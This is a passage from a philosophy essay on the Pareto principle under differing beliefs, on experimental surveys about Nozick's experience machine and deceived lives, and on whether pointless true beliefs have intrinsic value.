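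The two men can't both be right, because their chances of winning can't add up to 170%. Whoever wins, one man gains 1 and the other loses 5, for a total of −4. So a utilitarian who adds up their values should prefer that they stay at home, whichever of them is the better shot. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

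Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. His example in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people think the bridge will bring in a flood of goods and techniques and sweep away the old way of life, which they would welcome. The rest love the old way of life and think the bridge will leave it intact, adding only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but for incompatible reasons. Mongin argues that a preference by itself gives an observer no reason to favour an option. The reasons behind the preference might, but here they conflict. He doesn't conclude that nobody should build the bridge.

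Mongin assumes that the people in these examples are all rational, in the sense of having consistent probabilities and maximising expected utility. Spurious unanimity requires only different beliefs and opposed tastes. Suppose a town will show a film if it rains and hold a concert if it doesn't. One resident expects rain and prefers films, and another expects sunshine and prefers concerts. Both prefer this plan to the reverse, although they disagree about both the weather and the entertainment. Mongin shows that if two people's probabilities differ at all, and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many such cases under the standard theory of rational choice.

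Differences in belief also make it impossible to combine preferences in the obvious way. Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if everyone agrees on the probabilities, and both individuals and society maximise expected utility, a mild version of the Pareto principle implies that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Many utilitarians regard this as one of the best arguments for their view. But when people's probabilities differ, an observer who maximises expected utility and always respects strict unanimous preferences must, under some technical conditions, copy either one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. If she must also side with anyone who has a preference when everyone else is indifferent, no such observer is possible.

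The duel suggests why. An observer who averages the men's beliefs and adds up their utilities gets −4 and rejects the duel, but the Pareto principle requires her to accept it. If she instead gave all the weight to one man's values, she would be his representative, not a judge between them. According to Mongin, most writers keep the requirement that the observer be rational and give up the Pareto principle. He thinks spurious unanimity is a more direct reason to give it up, since it doesn't depend on showing that society should reason like a rational individual.

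Harsanyi's informed preferences would also prevent the duel, because if both men knew who would win, the loser would back out. But an observer who relies on informed preferences has to find out who would win, or at least what those preferences would be, while the proposed repairs to the Pareto principle require her to know less.

### Repairing the Pareto principle

Gilboa and colleagues apply the principle only to options where people agree on how likely each outcome is, such as a bet on a coin that everyone considers fair. They prove that society's utilities must then be a weighted combination of individual utilities, and its probabilities a weighted combination of individual probabilities. The duel is no longer a problem, because the men disagree about the odds and so the principle does not apply. The theorem does not fix the weights, so further conditions are needed to rule out a dictator.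 Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) also trace the impossibility to differences in taste and belief that cancel each other out, and find that preferences can be combined again if the principle is restricted.

Averaging people's beliefs is fair to them but does not guarantee accuracy. Mongin shows that an observer should sometimes reject even a belief that everyone shares. Suppose that one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without telling the other what they saw. An observer then asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning none or two. Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks there is a 10% chance that the other person has too, so she answers that the number is probably odd. If both give that answer, each has reasoned correctly from her own evidence, but the observer can infer that both drew white balls and that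 the number is therefore even.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the related objection that the restricted Pareto principle can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would reverse after pooling their private information. In Mongin's example, if the two people tell each other their first answers, each can work out what the other saw, and both change their minds. This is a reason to share what people know before counting what they want, but a hedonist could accept it as easily as a preference theorist, because it treats truth as a means.

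Another repair, proposed in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013), is that society should endorse a unanimous preference only if there is some belief that everyone could share and still have that preference. This permits ordinary trade. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, they can swap fruit and both gain. But it excludes some bets. Suppose Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two in three and Bill thinks it is one in three, so each expects to end up with about $1.33. The rule doesn't endorse their bet, because it is good for Ann only if the chance is more than a half and for Bill only if it is less, so no single belief could make it good for both.

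The rule rejects the duel, since there is no chance of winning at which both men should want to fight. It accepts ordinary investments even when the parties disagree. Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success, while Barry, an investor, thinks it has a 30% chance. The company will make $10 million if it succeeds, and Barry puts up $1 million in return for half the profit. He gains on average if the chance of success is above one in six, and Agnes is happy not to risk her own money. The deal makes sense for both of them on either estimate, so neither is relying on the other being wrong.

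But the shared belief doesn't have to be true, or even one that anybody holds. Suppose, to invent some numbers for Mongin's bridge, that those who want change value an upheaval at 4 and a little more convenience at 1, while those who love the old ways value them at −6 and 1. If everyone thought that an upheaval had only a 10% chance, both groups would still want the bridge, so it passes the test. But if the real chance is 90%, the expected total for the two groups is −1.6. The rule rejects agreement that depends on people disagreeing about the facts, but it can still approve a bridge that people want only because they are wrong about them.

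A stricter version, the one in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, counts unanimity only under beliefs that society can consider reasonable. If the evidence clearly showed that an upheaval was likely, the optimistic 10% estimate would no longer help the bridge's supporters. Somebody then has to decide which beliefs are reasonable, which brings back part of the problem Harsanyi faced when he asked what people would want if they knew the facts.

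Society can also avoid settling on a single probability. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses a result by Danan and colleagues that allows society to hold a set of probabilities, as long as each is a weighted average of individuals' beliefs. In the duel, society could put the first man's chance of winning anywhere between 15% and 85%, and the total would still be −4. But if society's estimate of the chance of an upheaval in the bridge case runs from 10% to 90%, the expected total runs from 1.6 to −1.6, so the preferences don't settle whether to build the bridge. The international organisation offering to pay for it would have to find out what the neighbouring country's businesses are likely to do.

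## Experience machines and deceived lives: what people's judgements show

Harsanyi thought people would refuse a fool's paradise even if it felt just like the real thing, and Moore expected his readers to think much less of a universe in which someone is happily deceived forever. Researchers can test these claims by asking people, and most of their surveys use Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment.

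### Nozick's machine and Kagan's businessman

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that gives people any experiences they want. Someone who plugs in floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She doesn't know this, and thinks and feels that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. In the original version she chooses two years of experiences at a time and comes out briefly to choose the next two. In a 1989 version she chooses experiences for the rest of her life and forgets having chosen them. Nobody needs her to stay outside, because everyone else can plug in too. Nozick expected his readers to refuse to plug in.

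Nozick gave three reasons for not plugging in. People want to do things, and the machine gives them only the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, the machine limits them to a world that other people have made up. To supply what the first machine lacks, Nozick then imagined a transformation machine, which would turn people into whoever they wanted to be, and a result machine, which would bring about whatever they would have achieved. He thought something would still be missing, because the machines would be living people's lives for them.

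Shelly Kagan's case of the deceived businessman involves no science fiction. As Weijers and Nicholls (2018) retell it, Kagan compares two businessmen who die equally content with their families, their work and their standing in the community. The first was right about all of these. The second man's wife was cheating on him, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had stolen so much that the business would soon be bankrupt. For a hedonist, the two lives were equally good, but truth-adjusted hedonism discounts the second man's pleasures. Nozick made the similar point that few parents would wish their children a happy life full of deceptions that they never discovered.

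The fact that most people value something doesn't prove that it is valuable. Most people value money, for example, and someone who doesn't may be making no mistake. So the experience machine doesn't refute hedonism outright, although many philosophers thought it did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* presents the argument as an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept the hypothesis that best explains what we observe. The inference has two steps. Most reasonable people say they would refuse the machine, although life inside it would feel much better, and the best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake. The best explanation of why it matters to them is that it is good for people in itself, which hedonists deny. In Kagan's example of the businessmen, most people think the first man had the better life, and the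 proposed explanation is that he did.

Preference theorists can accept the first step and stop there, since the machine denies most people something they want. Nozick thought this reversed the explanation, and that people want contact with reality because it is important. Silverstein (2000) defended hedonism by challenging the second step. He argued that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire for reality that leads people to refuse the machine. He therefore has to say that people who knowingly give up pleasure are still following an unconscious desire for it, for which he has no direct evidence.

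### How many people refuse, and why

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed first-year philosophy and marketing students. Each student read one of seven scenarios and explained their choice. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84%) would not plug in. Weijers classified about a third of these refusals as imaginative resistance, meaning that the student rejected the scenario's terms, for instance by citing responsibilities to other people. He attributed another tenth to overactive imagination, such as finding the machine scary or unnatural.

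These answers make the result less reliable but don't overturn it. If we discard all of them (about 29 refusals) and keep every answer in favour of the machine, 37 of the remaining 50 students still refuse. Some of the discarded answers may also be good. The Internet Encyclopedia points out that the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. However, 9% of those who refused said that coming out of the tank every two years would be depressing, a reason a hedonist could give.

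Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) tested a shorter version of the case, and 71% refused. They also asked about a pill that makes people feel much better without changing what they perceive, and only 47% refused that. The encyclopedia treats the pill as a separate thought experiment, because people who take it stay in contact with the world and only their feelings no longer fit their situation. Since almost half refused the pill even though people who take it can still have true beliefs about their friends and work, some of the resistance to the machine may have nothing to do with false belief.

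*The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 77% of philosophers said that they would not enter the machine. When Guido Löhr (2018) compared philosophers with lay people on several versions of the case, the philosophers were only slightly more consistent. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the lay people gave reasons that ignored the terms of the scenario or added something to it, such as one philosopher's reason that a girlfriend would be sad.

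### Turning the choice round

Nozick's readers are outside the machine when they consider it, so their refusal to enter may reflect status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay the same. In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. If they care only about pleasure and reality, where they start shouldn't affect their choice.

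De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked students whether they would leave a simulated life. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, tells you that there has been a mix-up and your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to unplug.

About 24 students answered each version. When real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half chose to stay. When they were told only that real life was nothing like the life they knew, 59% stayed. Basil Smith (2011) asked a similar question of a more varied group in two countries, and 71% stayed. The encyclopedia reports that only 13% chose reality in the reversed case, but that figure comes from the prison version, where 3 of 24 students did.

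The reversed case weakens the argument from people's refusals, but it doesn't show that reality is worth nothing to them. Suppose someone values what reality offers besides pleasure at *r*, the machine's extra pleasure at *h*, and staying where she is at *s*. If she starts outside, she refuses the machine when *r* + *s* is greater than *h*. If she starts inside, she leaves only when *r* is greater than *h* + *s*. With *r* at 5, *h* at 6 and *s* at 3, she stays put both times, because 8 is greater than 6 and 5 is less than 9. Her answers show status quo bias, but she still values reality almost as much as the machine's extra pleasure.

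Rach Cosker-Rowland observes in *Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine* (2017) that reversing the case doesn't remove the bias either, but only shifts it towards the machine. Weijers tried to reduce the bias with a story about a stranger who learns that he has spent half of his life in a machine and half in reality. He had nearly all his best experiences in the machine and nearly all his worst in reality. He must choose one for good, and won't remember choosing. About 55% of the 77 students surveyed thought that the machine would be better for him.

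Only 16% had accepted Nozick's original offer. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 percentage points of the difference to removing distractions from the story, 12 to having people choose for a stranger, and 12 to having the stranger start out half in the machine and half in reality.

Smith suggested that what looks like status quo bias may be a reasonable attachment to other people, since someone who leaves the machine loses everyone he knows. To test how much relationships matter, Weijers surveyed two groups of Americans who do small online jobs for pay. In the first, 42% of 140 people would accept a permanent place in a machine. The second group also read that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own and would never be in contact with them again. In that group, 68% of 101 people would accept.

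The machine would deceive people equally in both cases, so a wish for true beliefs can't explain why refusals fell from 58% to 32%, though a wish to be with particular people can. Weijers also found that people who had recently felt depressed, or who were interested in virtual reality, were more likely to accept the machine. These two correlations are tentative because he looked at many traits and had not yet corrected for multiple comparisons.

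### When happiness is equal

Cosker-Rowland also argues that the Boris result doesn't support hedonism. Someone can think that reality is good for Boris in itself and still advise him to choose the machine because it offers so much more pleasure. De Brigard's results fit this explanation, since far fewer students preferred the machine when their real life was in Monaco than when it was in prison. About 45% of Weijers's students chose reality for Boris even though most of his worst experiences had been there.

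Cosker-Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in real life. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose real life. Seven of the other eight seem to have ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The study had no box for people who thought the two lives equally good, which severely undermines it, according to the encyclopedia. Cosker-Rowland replies that people who saw no difference would have ticked each box about equally often, and that only one of the 73 said that it made no difference.

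Weijers and Nicholls have a more general objection, which they call the freebie problem. If the two lives are equally happy, choosing the real one costs Boris nothing. Even people who are almost certain that only experiences matter should choose it, just in case they are wrong. Geist (2024), in *Is The Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?*, sets this out as a sum. Let *p* be the probability that only experiences have value in themselves, *x* the value of Boris's experiences, and *y* the value that reality would add if it had any. The machine life is worth *x*, and the expected value of the real life is

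*x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*

which is never less than *x*. If *p* is 0.95 and *y* is 20, for example, reality adds 1 unit. Someone who is 95% sure of hedonism would then choose reality for Boris, and so would someone who is sure that hedonism is false.

The freebie problem also affects Kagan's businessmen. It shows that people could prefer the true life without believing that truth or reality has value, but not that they do reason this way. Cosker-Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and most said in some way that reality mattered in itself. Unless they invented these reasons afterwards, which is a real risk in such surveys, few were hedging against a small chance that reality matters.

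Weijers and Nicholls want researchers to go back to asking people to weigh pleasure against reality. They propose describing a very happy life in the machine and a slightly happy real life, and asking people to rate from 1 to 10 how good each was for the person who lived it. Both lives would be very different from the participants' own. People could then rate the two lives as equally good. But if the machine life got the higher rating, that could again mean only that pleasure matters more than reality.

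Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) give another reason to distrust judgements about lives that feel the same. The person living the real life does some good for others, unlike the person in the machine, so we may admire the real life morally and mistake this for thinking it was better to live. Hedonist consequentialists can count that good, because it consists of other people's happiness. A test of whether contact with reality adds to the value of an outcome therefore has to hold everyone else's happiness fixed too.

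De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, maintains that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse the machine. He also notes that people find meaning and fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users meet and build things through on-screen characters. This is a good reason to doubt that a worthwhile life must be lived in physical surroundings. But people who use Second Life know that it is virtual, and the friends they make there are real people, so their satisfaction is little evidence about the value of a life spent in error.

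### What the cases leave mixed together

Nozick didn't think his experience machine showed the value of true belief. He wrote that what is valuable is the connection with reality, "not simply having within ourselves true beliefs", and that true beliefs are better than false ones because they help connect us to it. He also wanted people to respond to the world and change it. A prisoner who has read a great deal may have more true beliefs than a busy farmer, but much less connection with reality.

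Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide", and Bramble thinks this may be literally true. To make its illusions convincing, the machine may have to change a person's memories so much that the person in the tank would be someone else. The encyclopedia replies that the scenario implicitly guarantees that you survive. But people who don't believe they would survive have a reason to refuse, even if they are hedonists.

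The cases in the surveys differ in several ways at once:

| What people compare with ordinary life | Happiness | Beliefs | Real relationships and achievements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine | Much higher | Mostly false | Lost |
| Cosker-Rowland's machine | The same | Mostly false | Lost |
| The second businessman's life | The same | False about what he cares about most | Lost |
| The pill | Much higher | Can stay true | Can be kept |
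| A machine for pure pleasure | Much higher | No illusions | Lost |

The last row comes from a study by Inglis (2021) at a Chinese university. She asked people to imagine a future in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives constant, heroin-like pleasure but no virtual world. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future that we should want. The others may have found it boring or disgusting to imagine, although it is neither for the beings in it. People can therefore strongly reject a life of pleasure even when it contains no illusions of, for example, writing a novel or making a friend.

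In every row with false beliefs, the person also loses real relationships and achievements. Nozick considered a case that better separates false belief from these losses, in which everyone floats in the same tank and shares one illusion. If your friends in the illusion are your actual friends, you really talk to them, and you can really prove a theorem together. You would be wrong mainly about things like trees and houses. Nozick found this less objectionable than the private machine but still objectionable. If most people agreed with him, that would be better evidence that being right about the world matters in itself, though they might still value real forests rather than true beliefs about them.

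### A case that varies only the truth of a belief

Suppose Rosa left school with an unsigned letter of encouragement, which she has kept all her life. She believes her aunt wrote it, but her teacher did. Both loved her equally and are now dead, and she will never learn the truth. In another version, the aunt wrote the letter and everything else is the same, including Rosa's feelings, relationships and achievements. If people still think her life went slightly better when she was right, the most likely reason is that her belief was true.

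It is harder to separate truth from love in Kagan's case, because it matters a great deal whether a man's family loves him. Let *b* be what their love is worth to him whether or not he knows of it, *m* what it is worth to him to feel loved, and *t* what a true belief on the subject adds. Four lives are then possible:

| | He believes that they love him | He believes that they don't |
|---|---|---|
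| They love him | *b* + *m* + *t* | *b* |
| They don't | *m* | *t* |

Kagan compares the two lives in the first column, which differ by *b* + *t*. If people think the deceived man had the worse life, this may be entirely because nobody loved him. The lives in the second column differ by *b* − *t*, so *t* is half the difference between the two gaps. If people rated the first gap at 12 and the second at 8, for example, *b* would be 10 and *t* would be 2. If they rated both gaps at 10, *t* would be zero, and the case of the deceived businessman would not support the value of true belief.

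A survey could show each person just one of these lives and ask how well it went, so that nobody could choose the true life merely because it meant giving nothing up. Bronsteen and colleagues used this design in two online studies, with 1,253 and 1,128 people. Their stories varied whether someone was happy, got what she wanted, or was successful, but not whether her beliefs were true. On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave an average of 5.02 to the happy but unsuccessful characters and 3.89 to the successful but unhappy ones. All three factors raised the ratings, and happiness raised them most. If truth matters to people too, its effect may be small, and a study would then need a large sample to detect it.

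Bronsteen and colleagues also describe the work of Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron (2019), which comes closest to the four-way comparison. In their first two studies, people read about a cheerful man whose family and friends secretly despise him, and rated his life before and after learning of the deception. His state of mind influenced the ratings most. The deception affected judgements of whether his life was good or enviable more than judgements of whether he was happy. But these studies compare only lives in the first column, so they can't separate the value of being right from the value of being loved.

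Kneer and Haybron's last two experiments combined good and bad circumstances with good and bad states of mind, as in the table. Good circumstances raised the ratings considerably, but much less than good states of mind did. The states of mind were things like mood and enjoyment, so to estimate *t*, the stories would also have to include what the person believed about the circumstances, and participants would have to count both true and false beliefs among the things they were rating.

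Even a clearly positive *t* wouldn't show whether Ross or Moore was right. Ross thought that understanding adds value whatever else goes with it, while Moore thought that truth mainly raises the value of goods such as love. Because Rosa's belief is about someone she loved, researchers would have to ask about a true belief that she has no feelings about to tell the two views apart.

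## How much a truth is worth: pointless truths and trades between beliefs

Philosophers call a truth pointless if nobody cares about it or can use it, such as the number of blades of grass in a yard. Such truths can help to decide between Ross and Moore. A true belief about the grass should be worth at least a little if Ross was right, and almost nothing if Moore was right. A hedonist will say that it is worth nothing.

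In the notation of the first section, a truth is pointless for someone when *u*, the value of everything about holding the belief except its truth, is zero. Any value the belief has must then be *t*, the value of its truth. The same truth can be pointless for one person and not for another. In *The Good and the True (or the Bad and the False)*, Whiting mentions the number of threads in his office carpet, which doesn't matter to him but would matter a great deal to someone who stood to win a billion dollars by counting them.

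Most people don't care whether the number of blades of grass in a yard is prime, and their indifference doesn't seem to be a mistake. Anyone who thinks true belief is good in itself has to explain why it isn't one.

### The ideal of knowing everything

Kvanvig (2008), in *Pointless truth*, argues that we are indifferent to pointless truths because we have little time and attention, and almost anything else is a better use of them. To see whether these truths have value, he asks us to imagine beings with no unmet needs and unlimited minds. He thinks the ideal for such beings would include omniscience, and so knowledge about the grass. Michael Lynch, who also thinks people should care about truth for its own sake, makes the same point. If we gave up nothing by believing the truth, he writes, "it would be good to believe all and only what is true".

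Wrenn compares a totally omniscient being with a practically omniscient one, which believes every truth except the pointless ones. Kvanvig doubts that the second being is possible, because it could not know which truths are pointless without knowing them. Wrenn replies that it could know that a question has a pointless answer without knowing the answer. He agrees that the totally omniscient being seems better in an important way, although it differs from the other only in its pointless true beliefs.

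This judgement is weaker evidence than it looks. Whiting points out that the value of believing *every* truth needn't come from the value of believing each one. A collector might pay a good deal for a complete set of common stamps but nothing for any single stamp. Omniscience is also knowledge, not just true belief, so people may be admiring the knowledge. And if God made and sustains every blade of grass, no truth about grass is trivial for God, though it may be for us. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, adds that what is ideal for God may not be ideal for people. For example, theologians have traditionally held that God is simple, meaning that God has no parts, but having no parts would be disastrous for a human being.

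Grimm also says that if he were immortal, and at some point counting the specks of dust on his desk became the most worthwhile thing left to do, he would conclude that immortality was not worth having. But this shows only that counting dust is dreary, which Kvanvig and Lynch can admit while still claiming that having the answer would be good. Whiting's version is better because it removes the dreariness. He supposes that someone could gain a true belief about one of his hairs without effort or sacrifice, with plenty of room in her mind for it, and he still sees nothing good in her doing so.

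Kvanvig and Lynch can cite one judgement in their favour. Suppose you can have either a certainty or a 99% chance of gaining a pointless true belief, without giving anything up for it. Justin Fisher suggested to Wrenn that preferring the 99% chance would be a mistake. Many people will agree, but you give up nothing extra by choosing the certainty, so the choice has the same freebie problem as the choice between two equally happy lives for Boris.

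### Wrenn's price argument

Wrenn therefore asks what people ought to give up for a pointless truth. His argument runs as follows:

1. If truth were better in itself than some other good, there would be a price, in discomfort endured or pleasure forgone, that people ought to be willing to pay for pointless truths. Anyone who refused to pay it would be undervaluing truth.
2. There is no such price. However small the discomfort and however many the pointless truths, someone who refuses the exchange is not undervaluing truth.
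3. So truth is not better than any other good. It is either the least of all goods or not a good at all.

Pleasure and beauty can be weighed against each other. Someone who wouldn't give up one more bite of chocolate cake to save the *Mona Lisa* is making a mistake about value, and so is someone who would sacrifice a great deal of happiness to avoid a tiny loss of beauty. But suppose someone can have either total omniscience with a headache or practical omniscience without one. Wrenn thinks there is no length of headache, however short, that this person ought to accept.

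Wrenn argues that we easily weigh truth against other things, such as avoiding headaches, though a defender of truth might deny that they can be compared. Given a choice between ending starvation and learning the ratio of Smiths in Smithville to Joneses in Jonesboro, everyone should end starvation. If other goods can outweigh truth, it is comparable with them.

Wrenn also compares truth with justification, meaning good grounds for a belief. Oracle A is right 60% of the time but gives no reasons, and what it tells you seems implausible. Oracle B is right 59.9% of the time and gives convincing arguments. You will forget the oracles afterwards and keep only the belief. Wrenn sees no mistake in choosing Oracle B, so truth doesn't always matter more than good grounds. But choosing Oracle B lowers your chance of a true belief by only one in a thousand, so it would be sensible even if truth were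 worth hundreds of times as much as good grounds.

Wrenn then argues that truth is not even slightly good in itself. If each pointless truth were worth something, enough of them should be worth a ten-minute headache. Suppose the headache has a value of −1 and each truth has a value of one millionth. Two million truths would be worth 2, and everyone ought to accept the headache to get them. Wrenn thinks that nobody would be wrong to refuse, even for a billion truths, and that the best explanation is that each one is worth nothing.

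Nobody can imagine having a billion more beliefs, so judgements about such a case are not very reliable. Many people also think that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one early death, yet they still think mild headaches are bad. But people ought to put up with some small inconvenience to prevent a mild headache, whereas Wrenn claims that nobody is obliged to put up with even a few seconds of discomfort for a pointless truth. That claim is therefore the stronger part of his case.

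His conclusion fits badly, however, with his view that one person may endure three seconds of discomfort for a pointless truth and another three minutes, without either making a mistake. If truth is neutral, a consequentialist has to say that both have made the outcome worse, unless the truth also brought them some satisfaction. A preference theory explains the two choices more easily, because it holds that the truth is worth more to the person who wants it more. A pluralist can also explain them if *w*, the worth of one true belief, lies somewhere between zero and a small positive amount, because neither accepting the discomfort nor refusing it is then clearly wrong. His argument does refute a pluralist who is sure that every true belief is worth something.

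### Diminishing value

Kvanvig and Lynch could say that each pointless truth adds less value than the one before. Suppose the first is worth 0.5 units and each later one is worth half as much as the last. The total is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which never exceeds 1. If a ten-minute headache has a value of −10 units, no number of pointless truths could outweigh it, even though each is worth something.

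Wrenn dismisses this idea because he thinks the intrinsic value of one belief shouldn't depend on how many others a person has. That is a weak reason, because a sense of "intrinsic" that strict would also prevent a belief's truth from making it good. A more serious problem is that the first pointless truth is still worth 0.5 units, so everyone ought to accept a headache that is 0.4 units bad to get it. Diminishing value therefore answers the argument about a billion truths but not the argument about a few seconds of discomfort.

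### Weighting truths by importance

Most pluralists prefer to say that truths differ in value. Whiting objects that if only important truths are good to believe, then truth isn't good as such. The objection succeeds if "important" just means useful, because then a truth's usefulness explains its value. But importance can also mean generality, as it does for Ross and the writers Thomas Hurka describes. In that sense, a fact about one yard on one afternoon has little importance because it covers hardly any space or time and explains almost nothing.

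Kvanvig similarly says that the value of a truth can be defeated if the truth does little to help us understand the universe. Whiting replies that this gives up Kvanvig's own position, because if a belief is good only when it explains something, its value comes from explaining and not from being true. This is too quick, since a false theory can be as general as a true one. A pluralist can multiply a belief's generality by 1 if it is true and by 0 if it is false. The theory that burning things give off phlogiston then scores zero because it is false, and the count of the grass scores almost zero because it is so particular. On this view, neither truth nor generality is worth anything alone, but truth is still part of what makes a good theory good to believe.

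If each trivial truth is worth almost zero, a billion of them still add up to something. The pluralist can limit their total value, as Rashdall's view of champagne and *Hamlet* required for lower pleasures. Or she can set the value of the most trivial truths at exactly zero, but then she has to say where trivial truths stop, even though the change from facts about one yard to facts about a meadow to ecology is gradual.

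Wrenn's test is harder to apply to general truths. Suppose someone could learn why the universe is expanding by enduring a one-minute headache, and she refuses. Many people would think she is making a mistake, but they may be thinking of the pleasure of understanding it. To isolate the value of truth, we have to suppose that she would neither enjoy the knowledge nor use it. Her refusal then looks much more reasonable, though people who love physics may still think she has missed something.

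### Weighting truths by interest

Grimm tries to explain the value of truths by the questions they answer. If you find a sheet of paper face down on a library desk, you will probably turn it over, but you won't count the specks of dust beside it. If you wanted truth as such, he argues, counting the dust would satisfy you as well as reading the paper. Similarly, he wants to read *Don Quixote* for its own sake because it is funny and poignant, not because he values reading anything at all. He has no interest in the fine print of a Sears catalogue.

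In the same way, Grimm thinks some kinds of question attract us for their own sake. The main kind has the form "Why are things this way rather than that?", such as why the tide is high at some times and low at others. He distinguishes this puzzlement from curiosity about what the stranger in the café is reading, which he traces to practical concerns such as keeping track of other people.

Alvin Goldman also gives weight to interest. In his theory of social practices, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, accurate beliefs have value when they answer questions that interest the person who holds them. This handles the grass example but gives odd results elsewhere. A donor who no longer cares whether her charity works would lose none of this value by being wrong about it, while a man obsessed with the number of his hairs would gain some by counting them. Whiting makes a related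 objection to limiting the value of truth to matters that someone has considered. Considering a question is worthwhile only if its answer is worth having, so considering it can't make the answer worth having.

Grimm avoids the problem of the donor because he thinks questions of the right kind have value even for people too tired or ill to care about them. But his criterion still counts trivial truths as valuable. We can ask why a particular hair is 45 millimetres long rather than 44, and that question has exactly the form he describes. He needs to add that some of these questions matter more than others, which brings back the need for weights.

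### Counting beliefs

To use the pluralist sum from earlier, *V* = *H* + *w* × *T*, we must be able to count the important true beliefs people hold. Grimm shows how easy it is to raise the count. Someone can join any two of her beliefs with "and", or join any belief to a random claim with "or". Paris is in France, so "Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese" is also true. A person with 1,000 true beliefs can make 499,500 new ones by pairing them. If each were worth *w*, joining beliefs would be among the best things anyone could do.

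One solution is to measure information instead of counting beliefs. Joining two beliefs with "and" then adds nothing, because the person already had that information. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed something like this for scientists, who he thought should seek answers that are both true and informative. If it is true, "Anna won the election" is a better answer than "Anna or Ben won", but it is also more likely to be false. Someone who cared only about avoiding error could always answer that Anna either won or didn't, which must be true but is uninformative.

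But a belief can carry more information without being more important. A belief that picks out one of two equally likely possibilities carries 1 bit, and one that picks out one of a million carries about 20. If we valued beliefs by their bits, and the yard were equally likely to hold any number of blades up to a million, knowing the exact number would be worth about twenty times as much to Marta as knowing whether her husband was faithful. Any method of counting truths therefore has to weight them by how much they matter, and those weights largely determine the result. The weights must apply to kinds of truth, since nobody can list the value of every possible belief.

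### Whether false belief is bad

If true beliefs have value and false ones have none, a person would do best to believe everything, since she would then have every true belief. William James made this point in the nineteenth century, and it is why most theories also subtract value for false beliefs. Littlejohn, in *The Right in the Good*, notes that the subtraction has to be larger than the addition if one truth and one falsehood together are to be worse than no belief at all. For example, a true belief could be worth 1 unit and a false one −2.

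Whiting goes further and holds that true belief as such is neutral, while false belief is always bad, even about trivial things. He thinks the usual arguments for the value of truth support only the claim that false belief is bad. Lynch, for example, starts from the truism that nobody likes to be wrong. Whiting replies that someone may hate losing marathons because it embarrasses her, yet not want to win them because the attention winners get embarrasses her just as much. He adds that you would decline an offer to fill your head with trivial truths but accept one to rid it of trivial falsehoods.

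Wrenn's test also counts against this view. Suppose you believe that you have 100,046 hairs, but you have 100,047. You might accept a correction that had no downside, but you would not be wrong to refuse one that gave you a headache. If pointless truths are worthless because we need not sacrifice anything for them, then by the same reasoning pointless errors are harmless.

On important matters, Whiting's view also implies that doubt is as good in itself as knowledge. Joan could rid Marta of her false belief by making her unsure whether her husband was faithful, without showing her the letters. If true belief is neutral, showing her the letters as well would have no further value in itself. People who think Marta should know will find this hard to accept.

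### Explaining the love of truth away

Wrenn accepts that many people feel omniscience is ideal and some pointless truths are worth pursuing. He argues that people would feel this way even if truth were neutral, so their feelings are poor evidence that truth is good.

One explanation he offers is that caring about truth for its own sake may be good for people, because research into questions that seem useless often produces useful inventions and many people enjoy finding things out. Another is that truth may be the built-in goal of belief, so it seems good in itself to anyone who thinks of herself as a believer, just as checkmate seems good in itself to someone playing chess.

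Goldman and Erik Olsson suggest the remaining explanation, value autonomization, in which people come to value a kind of thing independently because it regularly leads to something good. For example, people admire a wish to help others even when it leads to no help, and Goldman and Olsson think this is because such wishes usually do. They use the idea to explain why people value knowledge more than true belief, while still holding that truth is what is really valuable. Wrenn applies the idea to truth itself, suggesting that people come to treat true belief as good even when it gets them nothing, because acting on true beliefs usually gets them what they want.

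Goldman and Olsson offered no direct evidence for this process, but Wrenn points to psychological research on evaluative conditioning. When people repeatedly see something neutral alongside something they like, they often come to like the neutral thing too, which is why advertisers show products beside pleasant pictures. Wrenn conjectures that people would come to value truth in particular this way because they tend to credit their successes to their own skill and correct beliefs and blame their failures on circumstances, so they notice true belief mostly when things go well.

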